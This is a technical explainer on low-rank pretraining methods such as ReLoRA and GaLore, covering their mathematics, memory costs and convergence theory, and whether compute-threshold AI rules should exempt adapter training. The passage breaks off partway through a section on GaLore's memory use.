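# Low-rank pretraining (ReLoRA, GaLore) and the case for exempting adapter training from AI rules

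## How training changes a model's weights, and what an adapter is

Low-rank pretraining methods, such as ReLoRA and GaLore, train a language model from scratch with updates that need far less memory than those of ordinary training. ReLoRA trains a small add-on to the model called an adapter, merges it into the model's weights and then starts another. GaLore compresses the gradient, the table of corrections used to compute each update, and changes the full weights directly.

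Companies, researchers and hobbyists routinely train adapters to adjust existing models, and a law or treaty might reasonably exempt that work from duties that apply to other training. If a developer can use low-rank pretraining methods to build a full model entirely from adapter-sized updates, the exemption might also cover a large pretraining run that its developer presents as a chain of small fine-tunes.

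### Weights, gradients and the training step

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, most of which are arranged in matrices. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is a stack of similar blocks, each containing six of these matrices. To process text, the model multiplies lists of numbers by the matrices one after another to produce a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

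Training compares the model's next-token probabilities with real text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A confident wrong guess adds a lot to the loss, and a confident right one adds almost nothing. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity, where lower is better. The training software then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

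```
W(new) = W(old) − η × G
```

Here W is a weight matrix, G is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. G has the same shape as W, so the gradient of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers, one for each weight. A training run repeats the step with new text each time. In ordinary, or full-rank, training, every entry of every matrix may change in any direction at each step.

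Pretraining and fine-tuning both use this step. Pretraining starts from random weights and gives the model its general knowledge of language and the world. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025), today's leading models have more than a trillion parameters and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning starts from already trained weights and continues on a much smaller dataset, usually for a narrower purpose such as following instructions or writing database queries. The equation is the same for both, so a rule that treats them differently has to rest on facts such as where a run starts, how much data it uses and what the developer wants from it.

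### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

Few developers use the plain step above, because gradients vary widely in size between weights and no single learning rate works well for all of them. Most use an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into updates) called Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately (Kingma and Ba, 2014). For every weight w with gradient g, Adam keeps two running averages.

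```
m = 0.9 × m(previous) + 0.1 × g
v = 0.999 × v(previous) + 0.001 × g²
w(new) = w(old) − η × m / √v
```

The average m smooths out the noise of individual batches, giving a steadier direction. The average v tracks how large the gradient for this weight usually is. Dividing m by the square root of v makes the step roughly η in size, whatever the scale of the gradient. The full version also adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero and corrects both averages in the early steps, since both start at zero. Even after this correction, the averages are inaccurate at first, so developers usually start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually.

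These two numbers per weight are the optimizer state, and they take a lot of memory. *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the memory needed to train LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, assuming two bytes per number. The weights take 14 GB, the gradients and Adam's two averages take another 42 GB, and the intermediate results of the calculation add about 2 GB. The total of at least 58 GB is more than double the 24 GB on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Many training setups store the averages and a master copy of the weights at four bytes per number. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers, gives a figure of up to 16 bytes per weight for such setups, which would be about 112 GB for the same model. The survey also finds that AdamW, a close variant of Adam with the same two averages, remains the dominant optimizer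 for large language models.

A slow chip makes a training run take longer, but a chip without enough memory for the optimizer state can't start the run at all. Large developers divide the state among many processors, as *ZeRO* (2019) described for very large models, which requires traffic between the processors and more engineering work. Anyone without a cluster has a strong reason to look for ways of training fewer numbers at a time. That search, rather than any interest in regulation, led to the adapter and later GaLore.

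### Rank, and the LoRA adapter

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows in it. The matrix on the left below has nine entries, but each row is a multiple of (3 1 2), so its rank is 1. It can be written with six numbers, as a column of three multiplied by a row of three.

```
 3   1   2         1
 6   2   4    =    2    ×   ( 3   1   2 )
12   4   8         4
```

If the 8 in the corner becomes a 9, the last row is no longer a multiple of the others and the rank rises to 2. This is the same as adding a second rank-1 matrix with a 1 in the corner and zeros everywhere else. So a sum of low-rank matrices can have a higher rank than any of its parts, and ReLoRA depends on this. In general, a matrix of rank r is the product of a tall matrix with r columns and a wide matrix with r rows. When r is small, storing these two matrices instead of the full one saves little for a 3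 by 3 matrix but a great deal for the much larger matrices of a language model.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) applied this to fine-tuning. The method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the existing weight matrix W₀ and trains only a product that the model adds to it.

```
W = W₀ + BA
```

B is tall, with r columns, and A is wide, with r rows. The pair is the adapter. Software fills A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero at the start and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Training then updates A and B by the ordinary step and leaves W₀ alone. (In practice a constant scales the product, which changes nothing in the argument.)

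For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 128, B and A each hold 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 numbers. Together they hold about 1.05 million, one sixteenth of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Adapters are often smaller still, at 1% or 2% of the model, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026).

An adapter reduces memory and arithmetic by different proportions. W₀ no longer needs Adam's averages, but it has to stay in memory because the model still uses it. Every token still has to pass forward through W₀, and the error signal has to pass back through it to reach the layers below. For a square matrix of width N and an adapter of rank R, Thinking Machines count 3N² multiplications (each with its addition) per token in full training and 2N² + 6NR with an adapter. The adapter saves only the calculation of a gradient for W₀, which is a third of the work in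 full training. The table below applies that count, and the memory formula for LoRA in *GaLore 2* (2025), to the example matrix.

| One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Full-rank training | LoRA at rank 128 | LoRA as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in training | 16.8 million | 1.05 million | 6% |
| Weights plus Adam's two averages, in memory | 50.3 million | 19.9 million | 40% |
| Multiplications per token, forward and backward | 50.3 million | 36.7 million | 73% |

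An adapter run therefore trains very few weights but does a fairly ordinary amount of arithmetic per token. A rule-maker who calls adapter training "small" has to specify which row of the table they mean.

Hu and colleagues based LoRA on the hypothesis that the weight change a finished model needs to learn a new task has a low rank, even though its weight matrices do not. The hypothesis has held up well for fine-tuning. Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models and found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that every layer had one, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Learning became less efficient when a dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity. They also say researchers agree that LoRA does worse than full training in settings that resemble pretraining.

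Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. If the best possible weight matrix for a problem has a high rank, no optimizer can reach it while restricted to low-rank matrices. Training a single adapter on top of random weights is a poor way to make a language model, so a rule that permits it is not much of a concern. The harder case is a long series of adapters, where the result depends on what happens when each one is finished.

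### Merging

A developer can use a finished adapter in two ways. The first is to keep it separate, so the model multiplies its input x by W₀, multiplies x by A and then by B, and adds the two results. The second is to merge it by computing BA once, adding it entry by entry to W₀ and storing the sum.

```
W₀x + BAx = (W₀ + BA)x
```

The model gives the same outputs whether the adapter is merged or kept separate, for the same reason that 5 × 2 + 3 × 2 equals (5 + 3) × 2, though on a real computer they can differ by small rounding errors. The choice is therefore practical. Keeping adapters separate lets a server hold one copy of the base model and switch between many customised versions of it. Merging makes the model as fast as the original, because there are no extra matrices to multiply. A developer who has kept A and B can undo the merge by subtracting BA.

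The merged matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, like the one it replaced, and no separate adapter remains. Subtracting W₀ from the merged matrix gives a difference of rank 128 or less, apart from rounding, but only someone who has W₀ can do this. The merged matrix can also serve as the frozen W₀ of a new adapter, and ReLoRA repeats this cycle of training an adapter and merging it many times.

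### Training compute as a trigger for regulation

Lawmakers who want to single out the most powerful models need something they can measure, and most have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

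A compute threshold triggers extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing for dangerous capabilities, when a model's training passes a set number of operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act contains one, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the approach as broadly established among advanced economies. Proposals for international agreements also rely on compute thresholds. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which concerns a possible pause in AI development, treats FLOP as a strong primary trigger.

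Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute as the measure. Models trained with more compute tend to have a lower loss, and a lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities. Developers can estimate compute before a run begins, because they already plan large runs carefully, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model or the data. Cutting compute to stay under a limit generally produces a weaker model, which discourages evasion. And since compute costs money, the duties fall mainly on organisations that can afford them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each link in the chain from compute to loss to capability to risk is imperfect, and they want thresholds used only as an initial filter, followed by closer evaluation of the models it catches.

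They would also leave fine-tuning out of the count, because the known relationships between compute and performance concern pretraining, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to pretraining compute, and counting it would make many downstream developers measure and report compute again for every altered version of a model. The largest addition they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model at about 200%. They also cite estimates, however, that enhancements after pretraining can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

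There is a clear case for exempting adapter training. It needs so little memory that, as Li and colleagues note, individuals now fine-tune seven-billion-parameter models on consumer graphics cards with 24 GB. It is also so common that they call LoRA the standard approach to fine-tuning large models, and a regulator who required paperwork for each adapter would learn very little from the many filings. Most runs are small, because most fine-tuning datasets are small. But this only describes how people have used adapters so far. The formula W = W₀ + BA does not limit the number of tokens in an adapter's training data, or the number of adapters a developer can train and merge in succession.

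## How ReLoRA merges many small adapters into one full model

### Low-rank matrices can add up to full rank

The rank of a sum of matrices can't exceed the ranks of its parts added together. For any two matrices M₁ and M₂:

```
rank(M₁ + M₂) ≤ rank(M₁) + rank(M₂)
```

The sum can still have a higher rank than either part. In the earlier 3 by 3 example, adding a second rank-1 matrix raised the rank to 2, and adding a third brings it to 3, which is full rank.

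```
1                  0                  0                    3   1   2
2 × ( 3  1  2 )  + 0 × ( 0  0  1 )  + 1 × ( 0  1  0 )  =   6   3   4
4                  1                  0                   12   4   9
```

No row of the result is a linear combination of the other two, so the matrix has rank 3, the highest possible for a 3 by 3 matrix. The factors of the three products contain 18 numbers, twice as many as the 9 in the matrix.

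The inequality gives only the maximum rank of the sum. If the row in the third product were (3 1 2) instead of (0 1 0), it would repeat a direction from the first product, and the sum would have rank 2. A new adapter therefore adds rank only when it moves the weights in directions that the earlier ones did not use.

### The procedure, step by step

In *ReLoRA*, Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) used this property of sums to build a pretraining method, which they applied to language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The description below uses the notation of the LoRA formula, W = W₀ + BA.

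```
1. Train all the weights in the ordinary way for a while (the warm start).
2. Freeze W and attach an adapter BA.
3. Train A and B for a few thousand steps.
4. Merge: W ← W + BA.
5. Fill A with new random numbers and B with zeros.
6. Set most of the adapter's Adam averages to zero.
7. Drop the learning rate to zero, then raise it again over 50 to 100 steps.
8. Return to step 3.
```

The warm start is full-rank training. It took 5,000 of the 20,000 steps in the standard set-up, and 10,000 of about 30,000 in the best run at 1.3 billion parameters. Lialin and colleagues found it necessary for models that start from random weights, probably because the first changes to a random network need many directions at once. In their ablation (a test that removes one component at a time), it made the largest difference. The warm start also needs the full optimizer state, so a chip too small for full-rank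 training can't run it. An adapter exemption would not cover the warm start, since it is ordinary training under any definition.

Freezing W saves memory, as in LoRA. ReLoRA freezes only the attention and feed-forward matrices and adds adapters to them. The embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers) and the normalization layers still train in full. In the 350-million-parameter model, about 125 million parameters were being trained at any one time, more than a third of the total.

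Without the merge and restart, the rank of the total change to the weights could never exceed 128, the adapter's rank, however long the run lasted. Step 5 resets A and B because W already contains BA after the merge, so keeping the old values would count the same change twice. Setting B to zero means each new adapter, like the first, initially has no effect, so the model's outputs don't jump.

A can't also be zero. *SwitchLoRA* (Zhou, Wang and Xu, 2024) gives the gradients for one column b of B and the matching row a of A, where x is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output.

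```
gradient for b = (a · x) × g
gradient for a = (g · b) × x
```

Each of the adapter's two matrices scales the other's gradient, so if both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and the adapter would never change.

### Why old momentum pulls a new adapter back

These two formulas also explain step 6. At a restart, ReLoRA merges the old A and B into W, but Adam's averages for them continue to affect the updates unless the developer clears them. Adam built up the average for b while b was paired with the old row a. When a new random row replaces a, the factor (a · x) has a different size and possibly a different sign, so the stored average no longer describes a useful direction. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an update made without a reset would point in a completely wrong direction.

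According to Lialin and colleagues, the optimizer's old averages push the new adapter the way the previous one was going, so it works in the same subspace (the same small set of directions) and adds little to the rank of the total change. In their ablation, restarting without clearing the averages produced a model no better than one trained with a single adapter.

With the settings given earlier, Adam's average of gradients keeps only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its old content after 50 steps. But B starts at zero, so the old gradients still account for nearly all of B in the first few steps, and B then shapes the gradient for A. The average of squared gradients lasts much longer, keeping 37% of its old content after 1,000 steps, and continues to distort the step sizes. This account is an inference from the equations, and the ablation result is consistent with it.

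ReLoRA clears the optimizer's averages by magnitude, setting the smallest 99% of the values to zero. The paper's pseudocode lists only the averages for A, while its text refers to the optimizer state in general. The exact share made little difference above 90%. Keeping the few remaining values allowed recovery in as few as 50 steps instead of several hundred.

Step 7 is needed because clearing Adam's averages would otherwise make updates several times too large just when the adapter is least settled. Both averages restart from zero, so on the next step they equal 0.1g and 0.001g², and the ratio m ÷ √v is 0.1 ÷ √0.001, or about 3.2. If the gradient stays steady, the ratio climbs to about 6.6 by the twelfth step and is still above 3 after a hundred. Adam's built-in correction for early steps doesn't help if the software has been counting steps since the start of the run. Adapters make the problem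 worse because, according to Lialin and colleagues, they need a learning rate 1.5 to 2 times higher than ordinary training does. When the team reset the optimizer without lowering the learning rate, training diverged, meaning that the loss grew instead of shrinking.

The result is a jagged schedule. The learning rate gradually declines over the whole run, but at each restart it drops to zero and climbs back. Restarts still disturb training slightly. In *Investigating ReLoRA*, Weiss, Africa and colleagues (2025) saw the loss spike briefly at restarts before the models recovered.

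Restarting more often could in principle allow a higher total rank, since each new adapter can add new directions, but it also interrupts the optimizer more. Lialin and colleagues tried merging about every 100 steps while clearing the optimizer's averages only every 2,000 to 5,000, which produced worse models. Zhou and colleagues restarted ReLoRA more frequently early in training and found that the loss either diverged or fell slowly. In practice, ReLoRA uses a small number of long cycles, which limits how much rank it can add.

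### How much rank the cycles can add

By the inequality, the total change that N adapters of rank r make to a matrix has rank at most N × r. In the standard set-up, Lialin and colleagues trained adapters of rank 128 from step 5,000 to step 20,000, restarting every 5,000 steps. These three cycles give a maximum total rank of 3 × 128 = 384. The matrices in their 350-million-parameter model are 1,024 wide, so the adapters could change them in at most 384 of 1,024 independent directions, or 37.5%. This limit is calculated from the published settings, and no result in the paper depends on it.

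The finished matrices can still have full rank, because the random starting weights and the warm start supply the directions that the adapters don't. A matrix of random numbers almost certainly has full rank, and the warm start then changes it with no rank limit. Even a single adapter added to random weights would leave a full-rank matrix. The rank of a finished weight matrix therefore gives no information about how a developer trained it, but the rank of the change between two points in training does.

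Lialin and colleagues measured that change by taking the difference between the weights after the warm start and the weights after 20,000 steps. They then applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into rank-1 pieces and gives the size of each, called its singular value. The number of singular values above zero is the matrix's rank. They plotted the singular values to compare full-rank training, ReLoRA and a single adapter.

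With a single adapter, most of the singular values were zero and a noticeable number were very large, above 1.5. With ReLoRA, more of them lay between 0.1 and 1.0, as in full-rank training. The resemblance is limited, because at least 640 of ReLoRA's 1,024 singular values must be zero, apart from rounding. The minimum for a single adapter is 896, and full-rank training has no such minimum. The plots support the claim that ReLoRA makes a higher-rank change than LoRA, but they can't show a full-rank one. Weiss and colleagues read the plots similarly and find that ReLoRA most resembles full-rank training in the larger singular values.

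A longer run can allow more merge cycles, which raises the limit on how many directions the adapters can reach. The best run at 1.3 billion parameters had about 20,000 steps left after the warm start, and its matrices were 2,048 wide. Restarting every 2,000 to 5,000 steps, as recommended, allows 4 to 10 cycles, so at rank 128 the adapters could reach at most 512 to 1,280 directions. In a matrix 4,096 wide, the adapters alone would need at least 32 cycles at the same rank to reach every direction.

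Training may also fall well short of the maximum possible rank. Weiss and colleagues trained models of 11 million and 66 million parameters with ReLoRA, using ten cycles at rank 16 and no warm start. Compared with full-rank training, ReLoRA lowered the effective rank, which measures how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over its available directions. In the early updates, a few directions were far stronger than the rest. They suggest that small models already use too few of their directions, and that the merging that helps larger models doesn't help small ones.

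The calculation also assumes that W changes only through the adapters. Weiss and colleagues note that the adapters sum to the total change only if the optimizer applies no weight decay to W. Weight decay is a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

### Adapters that a developer never merges

Merging is a convenience. A developer could freeze each finished adapter, leave it beside W₀ and train the next one on top.

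```
W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x + … + BₙAₙx  =  (W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₙAₙ)x
```

A stack of separate adapters computes the same function as the single matrix made by merging them. This equivalence also holds during training, because the gradients for the newest adapter depend on the layer's input and the gradient at its output, which are the same in both arrangements.

A stack is also equivalent to one large adapter. Placing all the B matrices side by side and all the A matrices on top of one another gives a single pair with rank n × r. *FURINA* (2025), a paper on models that combine several adapters, uses this step to merge them into one adapter and then into the base weights without losing information. The table shows what happens as a stack of rank-128 adapters grows beside a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

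| Adapters in the stack | Highest possible rank of the change | Numbers in the stack | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 1.05 million | 6% |
| 8 | 1,024 | 8.4 million | 50% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 16.8 million | 100% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 33.6 million | 200% |

Sixteen adapters hold as many numbers as the matrix itself but can change it in only half of its directions. Thirty-two cover all the directions and so can represent any change to the weights, but they take twice the storage of the matrix. The ratio is the same as in the 3 by 3 example, where 18 numbers built a matrix of nine. The stack is also slower: with 16 adapters, the model does about twice as many multiplications in this layer for each token as it would after merging. A rule that depended on whether the developer had merged the adapters would treat two forms of the same model differently.

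Rounding can make a merged model answer differently from the unmerged version. Many developers store weights in bf16, a two-byte format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a small change added to a much larger weight can be lost to rounding. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares answers to 3,406 test prompts before and after 51 adapters were merged into bf16 weights. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, and only three adapters met the researchers' preset standard of at least 99% agreement and nearly equal scores.

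The loss can be larger. In *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), a rank-16 adapter changed one model's weights by less than the steps of the storage format, so merging removed much of what the adapter had learned. These losses come from the number format, and a developer can avoid them by storing the weights more precisely. Still, they mean merging isn't always the better choice. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that the developers of a 120-billion-parameter model abandoned merging after training with merges diverged.

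### The idea that training is locally low-rank

The ceiling describes what a chain of adapters can represent, but it doesn't explain why a series of low-rank steps should be a good way to learn. Lialin and colleagues propose that training is *locally low-rank*. The weights change in many directions over a whole run, but a low-rank update approximates the change well over a short enough stretch. If so, each adapter can approximate the change over its own stretch, and their sum can approximate the change over the whole run.

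The ReLoRA paper speculates that training changes a model's weights in a low-rank way over short stretches, even when the total change is high-rank. Earlier research found that models which are larger, or have had more pretraining, need a lower-rank update to learn a new task. Other work found that gradient descent tends towards low-rank solutions, and the "lottery ticket" studies found small subnetworks, early in training, that can learn almost as well as the full network. The paper's plots show that full-rank training produces a high-rank change over 15,000 steps, as the hypothesis predicts for a long stretch. At 1.3 billion parameters, adapters of rank 128 and rank 512 gave very similar results, which suggests that the smaller ones lost little between merges.

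Most of this evidence is indirect. The research on new tasks concerns fine-tuning, and Weiss and colleagues point out that its measurements come from a model of only 125 million parameters. The tendency towards low-rank solutions describes the end of training, so it is weak evidence about any short stretch before then. The most direct support comes from studies of gradients. In *LoQT*, Loeschcke, Toftrup and colleagues (2024) cite findings that gradients have a low-rank structure during training and that learning at any given time happens mainly in a small subspace.

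Researchers also disagree about how rank changes during training. Weiss and colleagues cite evidence that the effective rank of weight matrices rises gradually, while Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that layers start with full internal rank and lose it over time. The second account better fits ReLoRA's need for a warm start. The hypothesis that weight updates are low-rank over short stretches of training is a reasonable explanation of why ReLoRA works, but nobody has established how short a stretch must be for this to hold, or whether the answer changes for models much larger than those tested.

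### SwitchLoRA and LoQT

SwitchLoRA, a later method by Zhou and colleagues, keeps the adapters but replaces a few columns of B and a few rows of A at each step, where ReLoRA replaces the whole adapter every few thousand steps. It stores spare columns and rows in ordinary computer memory, enough of each to cover every independent direction in the matrix, so the total change can reach full rank. At rank 128 it begins by swapping about three columns and three rows per step, then swaps less often as training proceeds. After each swap it adjusts W to keep the model's output the same, clears the Adam averages of the matching row or column, and freezes that row or column for five steps. Each swap disturbs only a small part of the optimizer state, so SwitchLoRA can change directions far more often than ReLoRA. It also doesn't require a warm start.

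LoQT, by Loeschcke and colleagues, uses the gradient to choose each adapter's directions. At the start of each cycle it computes the full gradient of W once, takes the SVD, and fills one half of the adapter, a tall matrix P, with the gradient's strongest directions. It then trains only the other half, B, and merges the product PB into W at the end of the cycle. LoQT stores the frozen weights in four bits each, so rounding would erase a single small update. It therefore lengthens its cycles as training goes on, from about 100 steps at the start, so that enough change accumulates before each merge. It also initializes B to offset part of the rounding error. Like SwitchLoRA, it has no warm start.

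Loeschcke and colleagues also proved that, leaving rounding aside, training this kind of adapter between two merges is the same computation as running the simpler, one-sided form of GaLore. While P stays fixed, the gradient for B equals Pᵀ times the gradient for W (Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged). Training B with Adam therefore produces the same updates as one-sided GaLore, which compresses the full gradient with P, runs Adam on the compressed version and maps the result back.

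## How GaLore trains full weights through compressed gradients

GaLore produces the same kind of update as LoQT without attaching or merging an adapter. Zhao and colleagues train the full weight matrix and compress its gradient just before it enters the optimizer.

### One training step

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W and a rank of 1,024, a step runs as follows.

```
1. Compute the full gradient G.             G:  4,096 × 4,096
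2. Compress it:  R = PᵀG                    R:  1,024 × 4,096
3. Run Adam on R to get an update N.        N:  1,024 × 4,096
4. Map the update back:  PN                 PN: 4,096 × 4,096
5. Change the weights:  W ← W − η × α × PN
```

P is a tall matrix with 1,024 columns, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Multiplying G by Pᵀ gives R, which represents each column of G with 1,024 coordinates instead of 4,096. Multiplying by P turns those coordinates back into a full-length column. Adam only handles R, so its two averages are a quarter of their usual size. The constant α, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.25 in pretraining, acts as an extra learning rate.

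The formal definition of GaLore has a second projection matrix, Q, which compresses the rows too, so that R = PᵀGQ and the update is PNQᵀ. The working algorithm uses only P or Q, depending on the shape of the matrix. Using both would save little memory and discard more of the gradient. At this size, P, Q and Adam's two averages would hold 10.5 million numbers, compared with 12.6 million without Q.

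Step 1 takes as much computation as it does in ordinary training because, as *Optimal low-rank stochastic gradient estimation for LLM training* (2026) points out, GaLore computes the full gradient before projecting it. To avoid storing the gradients of all layers at once, the software updates each layer as soon as its gradient is ready, then discards it.

The projection adds some arithmetic. *Subspace Optimization for Large Language Models with Convergence Guarantees* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts 6bmn operations for the forward and backward passes on an m by n matrix with a batch of b tokens, and 4rmn for compressing the gradient to rank r and mapping the update back. With the 131,000-token batches that Zhao and colleagues used, the projection at rank 1,024 adds about 0.5% to the operations in the forward and backward passes. Excluding the computation needed to choose P, GaLore therefore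 uses about as many FLOP per token as full-rank training.

### Where the projection comes from

GaLore takes P from the singular value decomposition of the gradient itself, with the rank-1 pieces ordered from the largest to the smallest.

```
G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …
P = [u₁ u₂ … uᵣ]        Q = [v₁ v₂ … vᵣ]
```

The first r columns capture more of G than any other r directions could. The software computes these columns from the gradient at one step, then reuses them for a fixed number of steps, 200 in the original experiments.

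If P never changed, the weights could move in only 1,024 directions, much like a model with a single adapter. Each refresh opens up new directions, and four refresh periods, or 800 steps, would in principle be enough to reach all 4,096. Refreshing too rarely leaves training stuck in directions that no longer matter, while doing it too often wastes time on decompositions and disturbs Adam's averages. Zhao and colleagues found little difference between intervals of 50 and 1,000 steps, though a smaller rank needs more frequent refreshes.

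A refresh creates the same problem as a ReLoRA restart, because GaLore keeps Adam's old averages even though the new gradients use different coordinates. In *Fira* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the loss curve of a 60-million-parameter model trained with GaLore at a very low rank spikes clearly at multiples of 200 steps, exactly when P changes. The mismatch can occur even when the gradient has barely changed, because the decomposition may return −u₁ where it previously returned u₁, and the old average then points in the opposite direction. *GaLore 2* reports that this makes very frequent refreshes unstable but has a negligible effect at intervals of 200 to 500 steps. He and colleagues analyse one remedy, which is to map the old average back to full size and then compress it with the new P.

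### Why the gradient might be low-rank

GaLore works well only if a few directions account for most of the gradient. Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical argument that this happens during training. They use the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is never higher than the ordinary rank, and tiny singular values barely affect it, even though each one adds one to the ordinary rank.

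The argument covers "reversible" networks. In these, the output equals the input multiplied by some matrix (which may itself depend on the input), and the error signal travels back through the transpose of the same matrix. Stacks of linear layers without bias terms and with ReLU activations qualify. In such a network, the gradient of a layer has this form, with its sign reversed so that it points downhill:

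```
G = average over examples i of (Aᵢ − BᵢWCᵢ)
```

A depends on the correct answer, B on the layers above, and C on the input to this layer. If A, B and C stay constant and training uses plain gradient descent instead of Adam, substituting one step into the formula gives a recursion.

```
G(new) = G(old) − η × average of BᵢG(old)Cᵢ
```

Each component of the gradient then shrinks by its own constant factor, 1 − ηλ, at every step. Components with a large λ, which the network learns quickly, soon vanish, leaving the slowest ones. Lemma 3.3 in the paper uses this to bound the gradient's stable rank, sr, after t steps.

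```
sr(Gₜ) ≤ sr(G∥) + [(1 − ηλ₂) / (1 − ηλ₁)]^(2(t − t₀)) × ‖G₀ − G∥‖²F / ‖G∥‖²₂
```

G∥ is the slowest-shrinking part of the gradient at step t₀, when A, B and C become constant. λ₁ and λ₂ are the two smallest distinct values of λ. The fraction in brackets is below 1, so the second term shrinks toward zero. For example, if ηλ₁ were 0.001 and ηλ₂ were 0.01, the bracketed factor would fall below 3% in 200 steps. The stable rank then ends up no higher than that of G∥.

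The lemma doesn't show that G∥ itself has a low rank. A corollary limits the stable rank to half the layer's width, which is 2,048 for this matrix, or twice the rank GaLore uses. The corollary holds only if the layer's inputs span fewer dimensions than the layer has. A batch of 131,000 tokens gives a layer 4,096 wide far more inputs than it has dimensions, so they may not meet this condition.

A low stable rank also doesn't guarantee that a gradient compresses well. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a thousand of 1 has a stable rank of 1,100 ÷ 100 = 11, but its top 11 directions hold only 10% of its total squared size.

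Zhao and colleagues say in their appendix that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are not reversible. They offer a separate proof for one of the feed-forward matrices and leave attention for future work. That proof assumes linear activations, a stationary error signal and a fixed embedding matrix whose columns, one per vocabulary entry, are all perpendicular. The last assumption can't hold in an ordinary language model, which has far more vocabulary entries than embedding dimensions.

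The assumption that A, B and C stay nearly constant is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues say only that it can hold approximately for some time. *Q-GaLore* (Zhang, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) compared successive projection matrices in a 130-million-parameter model. Some layers settled into stable directions early, others were stable for only part of the run, and some kept changing until the end. A projection computed 200 steps ago probably still fits the gradient well in layers that settled early, and less well in layers that kept changing.

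### Does GaLore converge?

Zhao and colleagues also prove, in Theorem 3.8, that GaLore converges if P and Q stay fixed and the optimizer is plain gradient descent. The theorem bounds the size of the compressed gradient R.

```
‖Rₜ‖ ≤ [1 − η(κ − L_A − L_B × L_C × D²)] × ‖Rₜ₋₁‖
```

The L terms limit how quickly A, B and C can change as the weights move, and D limits the size of the weights. κ measures how strongly the network responds in the weakest direction that P and Q keep. If κ always exceeds L_A + L_B × L_C × D², R shrinks to zero. The appendix proof ends with 2 × L_B × L_C × D² as the second term, so the condition needs to be somewhat stricter than the theorem states.

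In practice, κ may be zero. It is the average over examples of the smallest eigenvalue of PᵀBᵢP times the smallest eigenvalue of QᵀCᵢQ. If each example is a single token, Cᵢ is a rank-1 matrix made from one input, so at any projection rank above 1 the smallest eigenvalue of QᵀCᵢQ is zero and the condition fails. The condition can hold only if many tokens share the same B, so that their inputs can be pooled into one C of higher rank. This follows from the paper's definitions, and the theorem gives no reason to expect such sharing in a transformer.

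Even where the theorem applies, it only shows that the gradient vanishes inside the chosen subspace. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee good performance overall, which is why they switch subspaces.

He et al. tested GaLore under more standard assumptions and found that it can fail. A training gradient is the true gradient plus noise from the batch. Early in training the true gradient dominates, so the decomposition picks useful directions. Near a minimum the true gradient shrinks while the noise remains, so the strongest directions may be only noise.

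Their counterexample is a simple quadratic problem in which the true gradient occupies some rows of the matrix and the noise occupies the others. Once the noise is larger than the true gradient, P contains only noise directions, so PᵀG contains none of the true gradient and training stops improving. They prove that GaLore fails on such a problem at any rank below full, with any refresh interval and any optimizer that works on the compressed gradient.

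They also prove that GaLore does converge if the gradients are exact, if the noise is equal in all directions, or if the batch used for the decomposition grows with the length of the run. These proofs use a momentum optimizer, not Adam. Normal language-model training meets none of the three conditions, because its batch size is constant and its noise is uneven. Even with exact gradients, the error bound grows with the ratio of full rank to chosen rank, raised to the power 2.5, so using a quarter of the full rank makes the bound 32 times larger.

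Their fix is to choose P at random, which can't systematically favour the noise. They recommend switching to it from ordinary GaLore only for the last part of training. In a 60-million-parameter model, perplexity dropped sharply at the switch. *GaLore 2* found that random projections made results significantly worse, which is compatible with this advice if random directions help only late in a run. The counterexample is a worst case, and developers usually stop pretraining well before the gradient reaches zero. The theory explains why GaLore could work and where it could fail, but experiments are needed to show whether it works on real models.

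### Memory for one matrix

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n, GaLore stores the weights, the projection matrix P, and two running averages, each the size of the compressed gradient R.

```
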